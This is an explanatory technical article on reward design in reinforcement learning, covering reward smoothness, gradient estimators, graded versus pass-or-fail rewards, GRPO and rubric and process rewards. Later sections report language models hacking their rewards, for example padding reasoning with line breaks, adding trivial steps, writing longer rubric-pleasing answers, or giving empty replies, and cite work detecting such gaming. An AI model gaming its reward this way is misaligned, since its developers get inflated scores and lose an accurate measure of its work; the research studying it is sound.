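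The 2024 hopper experiment shows the same effect. The landscape was fractal around the untrained policy but smooth around the trained one, which kept the robot standing. A reward for staying balanced can therefore lead training into a smoother region, but only after it gets through the rough one.

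## How do learning algorithms handle jumps and flat stretches in the reward?

Jumps and flat stretches in a reward cause more trouble for some learning algorithms than for others. Any algorithm that improves its objective by following the slope needs an estimate of that slope. The three common ways to estimate it require the reward to have different properties.

Stochastic policy gradients, which make actions with high returns more likely, need only reward values. Suppose the policy takes an average action μ(s), which depends on its parameters θ, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The slope of the objective is then proportional to

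E[∇_θ μ(s) · Q(s, μ(s) + σw) · w/σ],

where w is standard Gaussian noise and ∇_θ means the slope with respect to θ. The formula contains values of Q but no slope of Q, so the reward may have jumps.

Deterministic policy gradients remove the noise from the policy and use the critic's slope in the action:

E[∇_θ μ(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a)], with a = μ(s).

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) derives this formula from the first one by letting σ shrink to zero. The derivation works only if Q has a slope with respect to the action. The best-known algorithm of this kind is DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient).

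The third family differentiates through a simulator. Some physics simulators can compute how a small change in the policy's parameters changes each action, how that changes the next state, and how the new state changes the reward. Multiplying these slopes along the run gives the slope of the return. The resulting estimates are usually less noisy than those made from reward values alone, but the method needs usable slopes from both the physics and the reward.

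### A narrow target

Suppose an agent has one state and makes one decision. It earns a reward of 1 if its action a satisfies |a − 0.5| < 0.05, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is Gaussian with mean μ = 0.

The reward is flat everywhere except at its two jumps, so a simulator reports a slope of zero for every action the agent tries. The true Q-function is the reward itself, so an exact critic would also have zero slope. The expected reward, however, is smooth in μ:

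J(μ) = P((0.55 − μ)/σ) − P((0.45 − μ)/σ),

where P(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z. Its slope is

J′(μ) = [φ((0.45 − μ)/σ) − φ((0.55 − μ)/σ)]/σ,

where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the bell curve at z.

| Noise, σ | Expected reward at μ = 0 | Slope at μ = 0 | Expected reward at μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0000034 | 0.00016 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.0092 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
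| 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.04 |

At σ = 0.1 the objective is differentiable but almost flat. Only about one action in 300,000 earns the reward, so a batch of 1,000 actions has a 0.3% chance of containing a rewarded one. A batch that contains one gives an estimate of the slope about 300 times too large, and any other batch gives an estimate of zero. At σ = 0.3, about 33 actions in a batch of 1,000 earn the reward, which is enough to give a useful direction. This is a small example of how the number of actions needed grows exponentially when targets are narrow.

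Too much noise weakens the slope. At σ = 1 the slope is only a tenth of its value at σ = 0.3, because the agent's actions scatter so widely that moving the mean has little effect. Noise also makes the agent less accurate. With σ = 0.3, even a perfectly aimed policy misses the target 87% of the time (last column).

### Smoothing inside the critic

DDPG's critic is a neural network, which has a slope almost everywhere even if the true Q-function is flat. Training fits the critic's values but not its slope. Na and Lee trained DDPG on a task like the one above and found that the critic's values varied irregularly from action to action, which made its slope noisy and unstable.

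Their alternative, Soft DDPG, adds Gaussian noise to the next action in the Bellman equation, the equation that defines Q in terms of itself:

Q_σ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[Q_σ(s′, μ(s′) + σw)].

The actor then uses the stochastic formula with this critic, averaging over 50 noisy actions in each state. Na and Lee point out that Q_σ is the ordinary Q-function of a Gaussian policy with fixed noise. The method is therefore close to a standard stochastic policy gradient, although it learns from stored experience as DDPG does. In the one-decision task, Q_σ still has both jumps, because the immediate reward R(s, a) enters the equation unsmoothed. The actor's update smooths them out by averaging over noisy actions.

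Smoothing changes the objective, and Na and Lee bound the resulting error in the value function by

(σ√m/(1 − γ)) · (L_R + γ·L_P·V_max/2).

Here m is the number of action dimensions, L_R and L_P measure how quickly the reward and the transition probabilities change with the action, and V_max is the largest possible value. The bound shrinks in proportion to σ, but it is loose. With the paper's settings of σ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, one action dimension, and rewards between 0 and 1, values can't exceed 100, but the bound does whenever L_P is above about 0.1.

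It also requires a Lipschitz reward, so it doesn't cover the jumps that motivate the method. For the narrow target, an exact action of 0.5 earns a reward of 1. Smoothing that action with noise of σ = 0.2 lowers the average reward to 0.2, which is 80% less than the achievable reward.

Na and Lee compared Soft DDPG with DDPG on seven simulated control tasks, using both the usual dense rewards and discretised versions. In the discretised HalfCheetah task, for example, a running robot receives a reward of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 per step, depending on its speed. In Ant, a four-legged robot receives 50 the first time it passes each of six distances.

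With discretised rewards, Soft DDPG had a higher average return than DDPG in six of the seven tasks, over five training runs each. It scored 80 against 13 in Walker2d and 272 against 191 in Ant. In HalfCheetah, its lead of 1,698 to 1,599 was smaller than the variation between runs. In Humanoid it did much worse, scoring 144 against 580.

With dense rewards, DDPG did better than Soft DDPG in five of the seven tasks, including Hopper (1,244 against 884) and Humanoid (2,496 against 438). Na and Lee attribute such losses to the bias that smoothing adds when the value function is already smooth. Soft DDPG did better in Ant (3,742 against 1,704), but the researchers had tuned σ and the number of noisy actions on that task. Soft DDPG did poorly on Humanoid with both kinds of reward, which suggests that jumps weren't the main problem there. The humanoid's many joints may be one reason, since the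 smoothing error and the noise in the estimate both tend to grow with the number of action dimensions.

These results are modest evidence that an algorithm should avoid relying on the critic's slope when rewards jump. They don't show that the new Bellman equation caused the gains, because the experiments didn't include an ordinary stochastic policy gradient.

### Spreading a reward over time

Some agents learn a model of their environment, including its rewards, and then plan or practise in simulated runs. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) explains why sparse rewards are hard for such a model to predict. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 at a single step. If the model predicts that reward one step early, it is off by 1 at two steps, for a total squared error of 2. If it predicts zero throughout, the total is only 1. Unless the model can predict the exact step, it therefore has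 a lower error when it ignores the reward.

DreamSmooth replaces each reward in a recorded run with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

r̃_t = Σ f_i · r_{t+i}, where the weights f_i add up to 1.

Suppose this spreads the reward of 1 evenly over three steps. A prediction that is one step early now has a squared error of 2/9, while predicting zero has an error of 3/9, so the model has a lower error when it predicts the reward. The total reward in the run stays the same, apart from discounting.

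The researchers added this smoothing to DreamerV3, a widely used model-based algorithm. It then performed substantially better on three robot tasks: manipulating objects on a desk, turning a block in a robot hand, and loading rocks into a truck. Training more often on the parts of a run that contained rewards also helped on the desk tasks, but the algorithm learned more slowly than with smoothing, so the rarity of rewards was only part of the problem.

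In Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements, smoothing improved reward prediction for 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached. But agents trained with Gaussian or uniform smoothing scored lower than those trained without smoothing. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model began to predict rewards where there were none, because these methods also spread each reward backwards, to steps before the agent had earned it. Smoothing that spread rewards only forwards did better than no smoothing.

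The direction of smoothing matters in theory too. The researchers prove that forward smoothing preserves the best policy if the agent's state includes its history. The proof does not apply to backward smoothing, because the reward for a step then depends on what the agent does afterwards. A reward model trained on backward-smoothed rewards may reward a state that usually leads to success even if the agent never finishes the task.

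Smoothing over time also can't help a run that contains no reward. In *SLOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own version of DreamSmooth on robot-arm tasks that rewarded only completion, and found no significant gain over the same algorithm without smoothing. They argue that smoothing weakens the rare success signal without adding new guidance. The desk and hand tasks in the earlier study, by contrast, also had dense rewards.

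The test used a Gaussian with σ = 8 steps, which puts about 95% of a reward within 16 steps of success, so the reward would still have been flat for much of a 100-step run. Flat stretches are a particular problem for planners that try random action sequences in the model and shift towards the best-scoring ones. If every sequence scores about zero, the "best" ones are a random selection and give the planner no useful direction.

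SLOPE instead uses potential-based shaping, with the agent's own value estimates as the potential. It makes these estimates slightly optimistic by weighting underestimates at 0.55 and overestimates at 0.45 during training, so that many failures don't outweigh a rare success. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in 65% of trials at both pushing and grasping a cube, while the best competing methods succeeded in 15% and 35%, respectively. These figures come from only 20 trials per task. Learned values are also flat until the agent has seen some successes, and in most of the experiments human or computer demonstrations supplied the first ones. However, Li and colleagues report that, without demonstrations, SLOPE also learned some tasks that the standard algorithm failed to learn.

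### Spreading a reward over nearby states

A reward model can also be smoothed across states. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes*, penalise their model for predicting very different rewards for a high-reward state and a slightly altered copy of it. This widens the region where the model predicts high reward, which is meant to keep the agent from settling too early on one narrow solution.

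The results depended heavily on when smoothing began. In Catch Point, where the agent has ten chances to catch a target, the average return was 8.12 without smoothing and 8.49 when smoothing began after 10,000 steps. When smoothing began at the start of training, the return fell to −10.29. The researchers explain that the early reward model was so inaccurate that it gave the agent positive rewards for wrong actions, and smoothing then spread these errors to neighbouring states.

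Late smoothing may also do harm if the agent hasn't found any good states. In the hardest of Wang and colleagues' six tasks, even the highest rewards late in training were negative, and they argue that smoothing encouraged the agent to move towards bad states. But the average return was only slightly lower with smoothing (6.22) than without (6.43), and returns varied between runs by far more than that difference.

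### When simulator gradients mislead

Suppose a designer gives a robot a smooth penalty on its distance from a target, plus a bonus of 10 for coming within 0.05. The bonus affects a stochastic policy gradient as soon as some runs earn it, but it never affects a method that differentiates through a simulator, because its slope is zero on both sides of the threshold.

Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, identify when each kind of gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. With Gaussian noise in the actions, estimates from reward values are unbiased even if the reward or the physics has jumps, provided neither grows too fast. They prove that simulator gradients are unbiased if the physics is locally Lipschitz and the reward's slope changes continuously. A simple kink in the reward, such as the one in a penalty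 on distance, doesn't bias simulator gradients either, because a noisy action almost never lands exactly on it.

Contact between objects often breaks these conditions. A thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it, and a tiny change in the throw separates the two outcomes. Many simulators replace such jumps with steep but continuous transitions, for example by treating contact as a stiff spring. This removes the bias in theory, but may not help when samples are limited.

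The narrow target shows why. If each of its jumps is replaced with a ramp 0.001 wide and σ = 0.3, the slope is 1,000 on one ramp and −1,000 on the other, but only about one action in 1,500 lands on either. In 93% of batches of 100 actions, every slope is therefore zero, so the simulator's estimate looks perfectly consistent even though the true slope is 0.18. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". The average across many batches would be correct, but the variance per action is about 680, compared with about 1 for the estimate from reward values.

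They compared the two kinds of estimate in several simulated tasks. When one block pushed another through a soft spring, learning was faster with simulator gradients, but with a spring 100 times stiffer, reward values worked better. In a task with friction, learning was faster at first with simulator gradients, but performance collapsed when one object slid off the other. In a tennis-like task, the policy trained with simulator gradients missed many of the balls, while the one trained with reward values returned them. The choice of method thus affects both the speed of learning and the agent's final behaviour.

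Long runs add another difficulty, because simulator gradients multiply the slopes of many steps, and in chaotic systems the product can become enormous. *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulation* (2024) found in one example that the variance of these gradients grew exponentially after a collision. The variance of gradient estimates from reward values also increases with the length of the run, but it doesn't depend on how steep the physics is.

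One remedy is to combine the two estimates. If v₀ is the variance of the estimate from reward values and v₁ that of the simulator's estimate, the usual method gives the simulator a weight of

v₀/(v₀ + v₁).

With the steep ramps, v₁ usually appears to be zero, so the simulator's incorrect estimate gets all the weight. Suh and colleagues reduce that weight when the two estimates differ by more than a chosen tolerance. In the friction and tennis tasks, this method learned slightly faster than one that used only reward values.

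Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments. They confirmed that simulator gradients fail near jumps, but found that the right tolerance ranged from 0.005 to 100 million depending on the task. They propose a test that compares how much the slopes vary with how much the rewards vary. The algorithm uses simulator gradients only if, with a small allowance for sampling error,

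variance of slopes ≥ 1.4·(variance of rewards)/σ² − 2·(average slope)².

The test is based on the idea that a smooth function's values can't vary much unless its slope is large or also varies. For the narrow target at σ = 0.3, the right-hand side is about 0.5 and the variance of the slopes is 0, so the algorithm correctly switches to reward values. At σ = 0.1, most batches contain no reward. In those batches, both sides are zero and the test passes, but neither estimate provides any guidance. The factor of 1.4 is adjustable, and one setting worked in all the tasks from the 2022 study.

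Onoda and colleagues then tested how much this bias matters in more standard robot tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, and training the Hopper and Ant robots to move. They made the test harder by making contact 50 times stiffer for Hopper and 10 times stiffer for Ant. Even with tuning, Suh and colleagues' safeguard did no better than ordinary variance weighting. Calculating the weights separately for each time step and each part of the action, with no check for jumps, gave the best results on both Hopper and Ant. Onoda and colleagues conclude that noisy estimates, rather than hidden bias, were the main obstacle in these tasks.

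That conclusion applies to stiff contact, where the slopes are steep but finite. It doesn't extend to a reward with a true threshold, where the slope is zero at every sample, however many the algorithm takes. A designer who wants simulator gradients to respond to such a threshold has to replace it with a ramp wide enough for the agent's actions to land on it regularly.

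## Is a graded reward better than a pass-or-fail one?

A pass-or-fail reward gives the agent credit only for meeting a fixed standard, while a graded reward also gives credit for coming close. Grading helps most when the agent would almost never succeed by chance. It can do harm if coming close isn't real progress, or if the agent can get more reward by staying close than by finishing.

### Common graded rewards

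Most hand-written graded rewards depend on an error d, such as a robot's distance from its target. The table shows how much the reward rises per unit of progress for five common forms at three distances.

| Reward | Slope at d = 0.1 | Slope at d = 1 | Slope at d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative distance, −d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative squared distance, −d² | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| Exponential kernel, e^(−d) | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
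| Gaussian kernel, e^(−d²/2) | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.00002 |
| Tolerance function: 1 up to d = 0.5, falling to 0 at d = 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the reward is −d², where d is the distance to the target, its slope is steep far from the target and almost flat close to it, so the agent gains little reward by removing small errors. Suppose a robot makes a single move and loses 0.2 reward per unit travelled. With −d² it stops 0.1 short of the target, because going further would lose more reward than it gains, whereas with −d it goes all the way to the target.

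The two kernels have the opposite weakness, since they are almost flat far from the target. Dividing d by a width ℓ extends their reach but flattens them near the target. Widening the Gaussian from ℓ = 1 to ℓ = 5 raises its slope at d = 5 from 0.00002 to 0.12, but lowers its slope at d = 0.1 from 0.10 to 0.004. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), which is about controlling plasma in a fusion device, describes the same trade-off. A loose setting makes a reward signal easier to find but precise control harder to learn, because each improvement changes the reward less. Adding a narrow kernel to a wide one gives some slope both near the target and far from it.

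A tolerance function pays the full reward anywhere in an acceptable range. This is often closer to the true objective than a sharp peak, because designers rarely care about errors below a certain size. In *Do Math Reasoning LLMs Help Predict the Impact of Public Transit Events?* (2025), a language model's prediction with error d earns

1 − (d/δ)^α

if d is below a tolerance δ, and nothing otherwise. A prediction that is off by half the tolerance earns 0.5 when α = 1 and 0.999 when α = 10. As α grows, the reward approaches pass-or-fail, and its slope at the edge, α/δ, grows without limit.

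Kernels and tolerance functions stay between 0 and 1, so at γ = 0.99 no return can exceed 100. Negative squared distance has no lower bound, so a few runs that end far from the target can dominate a critic's training. Clipping it at −1 would set a bound, but every position more than 1 unit away would then get the same reward.

Bounded terms also make a weighted sum easier to interpret, since a term with weight 0.3 adds at most 0.3 per step. The weight doesn't determine how strongly the term guides the agent, though. Even a heavily weighted kernel has almost no influence on an agent far from the target, where the kernel is nearly flat.

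Some designers multiply reward terms instead of adding them. *Nested Mixture of Experts* (2020) rewards a simulated one-legged hopper with the product of two tolerance functions. The height term is 1 above a height of 0.7 and 0 below it, while the speed term is 1 above a speed of 2 and falls linearly below that over a margin of 2. An upright hopper moving at speed 1 earns about half the full reward, and one standing still earns little or nothing. With an average of the two terms, standing still would earn about half. The drawback of a product is that a hopper below the required height earns nothing at any speed, so it gets no feedback on how fast it moves.

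A smooth reward is different from a reward for smooth motion. Robot designers often subtract a penalty such as 0.1·(aₜ − aₜ₋₁)², which discourages abrupt changes from one action to the next. A penalty with a jump in it, such as −1 whenever the action changes by more than 0.2, can also produce smooth motion. Conversely, a robot trained on the smooth reward −d² may accelerate and brake as hard as it can, because that gets it to the target soonest. (Either penalty requires the agent's state to include its previous action, since otherwise the reward isn't Markov.)

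### Hovering beside the goal

Suppose the designer of the line robot keeps the +10 for reaching position 10 and pays 1 − d/10 for every other step, where d is the distance from the goal after the step. Staying at position 9 earns 0.9 per step, which is worth

0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90.

Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, so a good learner will walk to position 9 and stay there. Even waiting one step before finishing raises the return from 10 to 0.9 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.8.

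A time limit doesn't solve this. If at least 12 steps remain, waiting at 9 until the end is worth more than finishing at once. A robot that knows how much time is left would do even better by waiting until the last step to enter the goal.

Changing how runs end can remove the incentive to stay at 9. If the run continues after the robot reaches the goal and each step there earns 1, staying at the goal earns 100 in total, while staying at 9 earns 90. If the run has to end at the goal, a final reward above 90 is enough. The designer can also subtract 1 from the reward for every ordinary step, so that staying at 9 earns -0.1 per step, or -10 in total.

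Penalties are risky when a run can also end in failure. Suppose position 0 is an exit with a reward of 0, and the designer has removed the +10 reward at the goal. From position 1, the robot would accumulate about 3.5 in penalties on the way to the goal, so it will take the exit.

A progress reward pays for the change in distance, so waiting earns nothing. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* uses one for its crystal-turning agent:

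100·(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ)/(d₀·√t),

where d₀ is the initial angle from the target and t is the number of steps so far. The agent gets another 100 if it comes within five degrees of the target in 50 steps. Dividing by √t makes early progress worth more, but it also makes moving back cheaper than the earlier advance. From 40 degrees away, turning 10 degrees closer and then back again earns 25 − 17.7 = 7.3. This is too little to compete with the 100 for success. Potential-based shaping closes the loophole entirely, because its terms cancel even after discounting.

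A sparse reward eventually worked as well as a graded one for this agent, but the comparison used cubic crystals, where any of several equivalent orientations counts as success. An untrained agent probably finds one of them by chance more often than it would with less symmetrical crystals, so the comparison may understate the benefit of a graded reward in harder cases.

### Automatic checks and unanimous groups

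Developers face the same choice when they train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the correct one, and in coding it runs tests. The usual reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes G answers to the same question, the checker scores them, and answer i receives an advantage of

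Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

If all the answers get the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the question teaches the model nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, this happens with probability

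p^G + (1 − p)^G,

as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain.

| Success rate | Unanimous groups of 8 | Unanimous groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 10% | 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | practically none |

Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all right or all wrong, based on recorded success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems. The groups that are all right are less of a loss because the model can already solve those problems. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) measured only the groups in which every answer failed, which made up 18% of the total in one training set-up.

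Larger groups help, but harder questions need many more answers. At a success rate of 50%, a group of 11 answers gives 95% of the average update that a very large group would give. At 5%, the model has to write 69 answers to reach the same level.

Developers can also choose their questions more carefully while keeping the pass-or-fail reward. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and draws new ones. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the model has already used computation to write the discarded answers, and proposes predicting each question's difficulty beforehand. *Where Groups Split* (2026) gives more weight to questions that are likely to produce mixed results. In tests with two small models, this improved on ordinary GRPO in mathematics and logic.

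A graded reward can distinguish between answers that all fail. In GRPO, however, dividing by σ, the standard deviation of the group's scores, magnifies small differences. If seven answers score 0.50 and the eighth scores 0.51, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it were right and the other seven wrong. If the scores contain random errors of that size, the model learns from noise. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division, so small differences in score produce small updates.

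### What grading adds

Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to use image tools, such as marking points on a chart. Their pass-or-fail reward required a mark to be within 10 pixels of the correct place. The graded reward was

max(0, 1 − d/T),

where T for a point was a quarter of the image's diagonal. The model used the point-marking tool 0.23 times per example with the pass-or-fail reward and 0.643 times with the graded one. Dong and colleagues explain that early in training the model almost never made a mark accurate enough to earn the pass-or-fail reward. On a square image 768 pixels wide, a random mark lands within 10 pixels of a given point about once in 1,900 tries, but within a quarter of the diagonal up to 39% of the time.

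The effect on final answers was much smaller, with accuracy on a chart benchmark rising from 37.9% to 39.1%. The graded reward also accepted much larger errors, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of grading from that of a wider target. A pass-or-fail reward with a tolerance of 100 pixels might have helped too.

Pass-or-fail rewards can become extremely sparse when an answer has to meet many conditions. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), only 21 of 6,000 answers received any reward under a pass-or-fail scheme, and answers that scored as high as 0.92 received none. If the 21 successes were spread evenly across the groups of six answers, about 98% of the groups would have contained no successes. Graded versions of the reward gave some reward to 62% of answers.

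### Accurate scores that teach slowly

Avoiding exact ties isn't enough if the scores are still very close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance of the reward over the answers that the current model gives to a question. They prove that a low reward variance makes the objective landscape nearly flat. The minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows in proportion to

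(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold.

Reward variance is separate from accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give all the answers nearly the same score. To test the effect of low variance, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. They made a copy that ranked answers in the same order but with scores closer together, and put all the reward models they compared on the same overall scale.

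The copy had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of only 0.111. The language model improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, which had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 but correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. Early in training, a less accurate reward model even worked better than the stand-in itself, whose variance was 0.256. With longer training, though, progress under the less accurate models stopped sooner and sometimes reversed. Accuracy still matters because high variance makes the language model change quickly, but not necessarily in the right direction.

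A graded reward can have lower variance than a pass-or-fail one. A pass-or-fail reward with a 50% success rate has a variance of 0.25, while graded scores between 0.6 and 0.7 have a variance of at most 0.0025. The variance also depends on the model being trained, so a reward that is almost flat for a weak model may work well for a stronger one.

When another language model does the scoring, rounding can hide differences. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, use a judge that rates proof steps with a whole number from 1 to 5, so true scores of 3.6 and 4.4 would both become 4. They recover a finer score by averaging the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If it gives 40% to a 3 and 60% to a 4, the score is 3.6.

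### Partial credit for code

A program can be graded by the share of tests it passes. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward, which is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. In the main experiment, partial credit sped up early learning but made little difference by the end. On new problems, 40.9% of attempts passed every test after training with partial credit, compared with 40.6% after training with pass-or-fail.

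With partial credit, the model had a 55.6% chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 57.6% without it. The chance was also about two points lower with partial credit in three more experiments, which used other base models or another algorithm.

Li and colleagues traced the problem to the direction of the updates. In one task, the program has to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied all the numbers together, then divided by each one. The product became so large that the program ran out of time, but it still passed 84% of the tests. Another attempt took a better approach but scored lower because of a logical error. Partial credit therefore made the model more likely to use the slow method and less likely to use the one that needed only a small correction.

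The researchers examined 392 problems on which no attempt had passed every test, and used a language model to sort the attempts into fixable ones and dead ends. In 57% of the problems, partial credit reinforced at least one dead end and penalised at least one fixable attempt. They also measured how much one training update changed the probability of a known correct solution to each problem. The change was close to zero, because the effects of different attempts tended to cancel out.

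Using partial credit for only the first third of training removed the disadvantage, with a 57.8% chance of success in 16 attempts, but gave no clear advantage over pass-or-fail. Weighting the harder tests more heavily did not help. Counting the checks passed may work better for work like T1's command-line tasks, if each check corresponds to a stage that every good solution has to complete.

### Rubrics

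Many questions have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model judge which ones an answer meets. The rubric reward in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is

(weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent)/(sum of all weights).

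Suppose a medical rubric gives weight 5 to naming the likely diagnosis, 3 to advising urgent care and 2 to not recommending an unproven drug. An answer that names the diagnosis and doesn't recommend the drug scores 0.7. An empty answer still scores 0.2 because it doesn't recommend the drug.

Graded rewards can usefully distinguish between failures. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, a model rewrites search queries. A rewrite that recovers the key name scores higher than one that doesn't, even if no rewrite finds the answer.

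However, the quality of the reward depends on the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three more capable models check the criteria that the judge newly credited it with meeting. With the weak judge, the share of these credits that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often accepted half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for a claim that the answer implied but never stated.

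A better judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. Even when the model was trained with the strong judge, evaluators that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less concise and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for the content they included, and so encouraged longer answers with more claims.

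*Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects such gaming by tracking the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. The warning sign is a gap that widens during training, since a judge that is always slightly generous adds only a constant amount. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, build known biases into the judge so they can tell when a model begins to exploit one.

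### Scoring each step

A process reward scores each step of a solution. This shows the model where it went wrong, but it can recreate the hovering problem if the model collects reward by adding steps instead of by waiting. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a solution with ten easy steps scored 0.9 each earns 9, while one with three perfect steps earns 3.

Averaging the step scores doesn't fully remove the incentive to add trivial steps. A four-step solution with one wrong step averages 0.75, and adding six trivial correct steps would raise the average to 0.9. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the average step score and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. Both the reward and the number of steps kept rising during training.

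Correcting for length can make a model write too few steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one way of comparing process rewards within a group penalised solutions with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into a single very long step. In another case it replied "Thank you" or gave an empty answer. Adding an automatic check of the final answer helped, but training still collapsed at training step 365 when the researchers doubled the weight of the process rewards.

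Models have exploited other graded measures in similar ways:

- *Chart-RVR* (2025) rewarded longer reasoning, and the model sometimes filled the space with line breaks.
- *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for covering the points in human critiques, and it wrote an excessive number of critiques. After a change to the measure, it repeated the same critique.
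- *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes process rewards that rose quickly while the answers became repetitive and less accurate. Tying the step rewards to the final result prevented this.

When a model exploits a reward with several parts, Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends making the other parts depend on correctness. If correctness and style each count for half, a polished wrong answer earns 0.5, but it earns nothing if the designer multiplies the two scores. The drawback, as with the hopper, is that all wrong answers again earn the same reward, so the model needs some correct ones to learn from.

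### When pass-or-fail is preferable

A pass-or-fail reward is better when the check closely matches the true objective, the agent already succeeds some of the time, and there is no reliable measure of how close an attempt came to success. With GRPO and eight answers per question, more than half the groups contain both passing and failing answers when the success rate is between about 8% and 92%. With 16 answers, the range is about 4% to 96%.

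Below that range, a designer might first try easier questions or larger groups, although larger groups can't help a model that never succeeds. A graded reward is safer when it measures closeness in a clear physical sense, such as how close a crystal's angle or a mark's position on an image is to the correct value, than when it counts tests passed or criteria met. Once the model succeeds often, the designer can switch to a pass-or-fail reward, which removes any remaining incentive to collect partial credit.

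Pass-or-fail rewards can still go wrong if the check leaves something out. Dong and colleagues tried a fixed bonus whenever the model used a tool and answered correctly, but the model often wrote its answer before calling the tool.

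## How are rewards derived from logic, control theory and geometry?

Designers can build graded rewards from functions in logic, control theory and geometry that measure progress or danger. Many of these functions have useful proven properties, some of which carry over to the reward. To build such a reward, the designer has to know something about the task beforehand, such as how to detect an event or roughly how the robot moves.

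### Turning a formula into a reward machine

Suppose a robot must visit A, then B, and never enter C. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for conditions on the order of events, expresses this as

F(A ∧ F B) ∧ G ¬C,

where F means "eventually", G means "always", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A small automaton can follow the robot's progress. It starts in a state called "waiting for A", moves to "waiting for B" when the robot reaches A, and moves to "done" when the robot reaches B. If the robot enters C before then, the automaton moves to "failed".

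Attaching a reward to each transition turns the automaton into a reward machine, which supplies the memory a Markov reward lacks. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines the simplest form as a finite set of machine states, a start state, some terminal states, and rules for the next machine state and the reward. Both rules depend only on the current machine state and the events the robot has just triggered. The table gives the machine for this task, with shaping rewards at γ = 0.9 added in the last two columns.

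| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward | Shaped, Φ = v | Shaped, Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for A | A | Waiting for B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting for A | C | Failed | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Waiting for A | anything else | Waiting for A | 0 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Waiting for B | B | Done | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Waiting for B | C | Failed | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Waiting for B | anything else | Waiting for B | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

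The run ends at B, so for this machine "never C" means "no C before the task is done". If the run continued after B, the machine would have to check for C forever and could never signal success.

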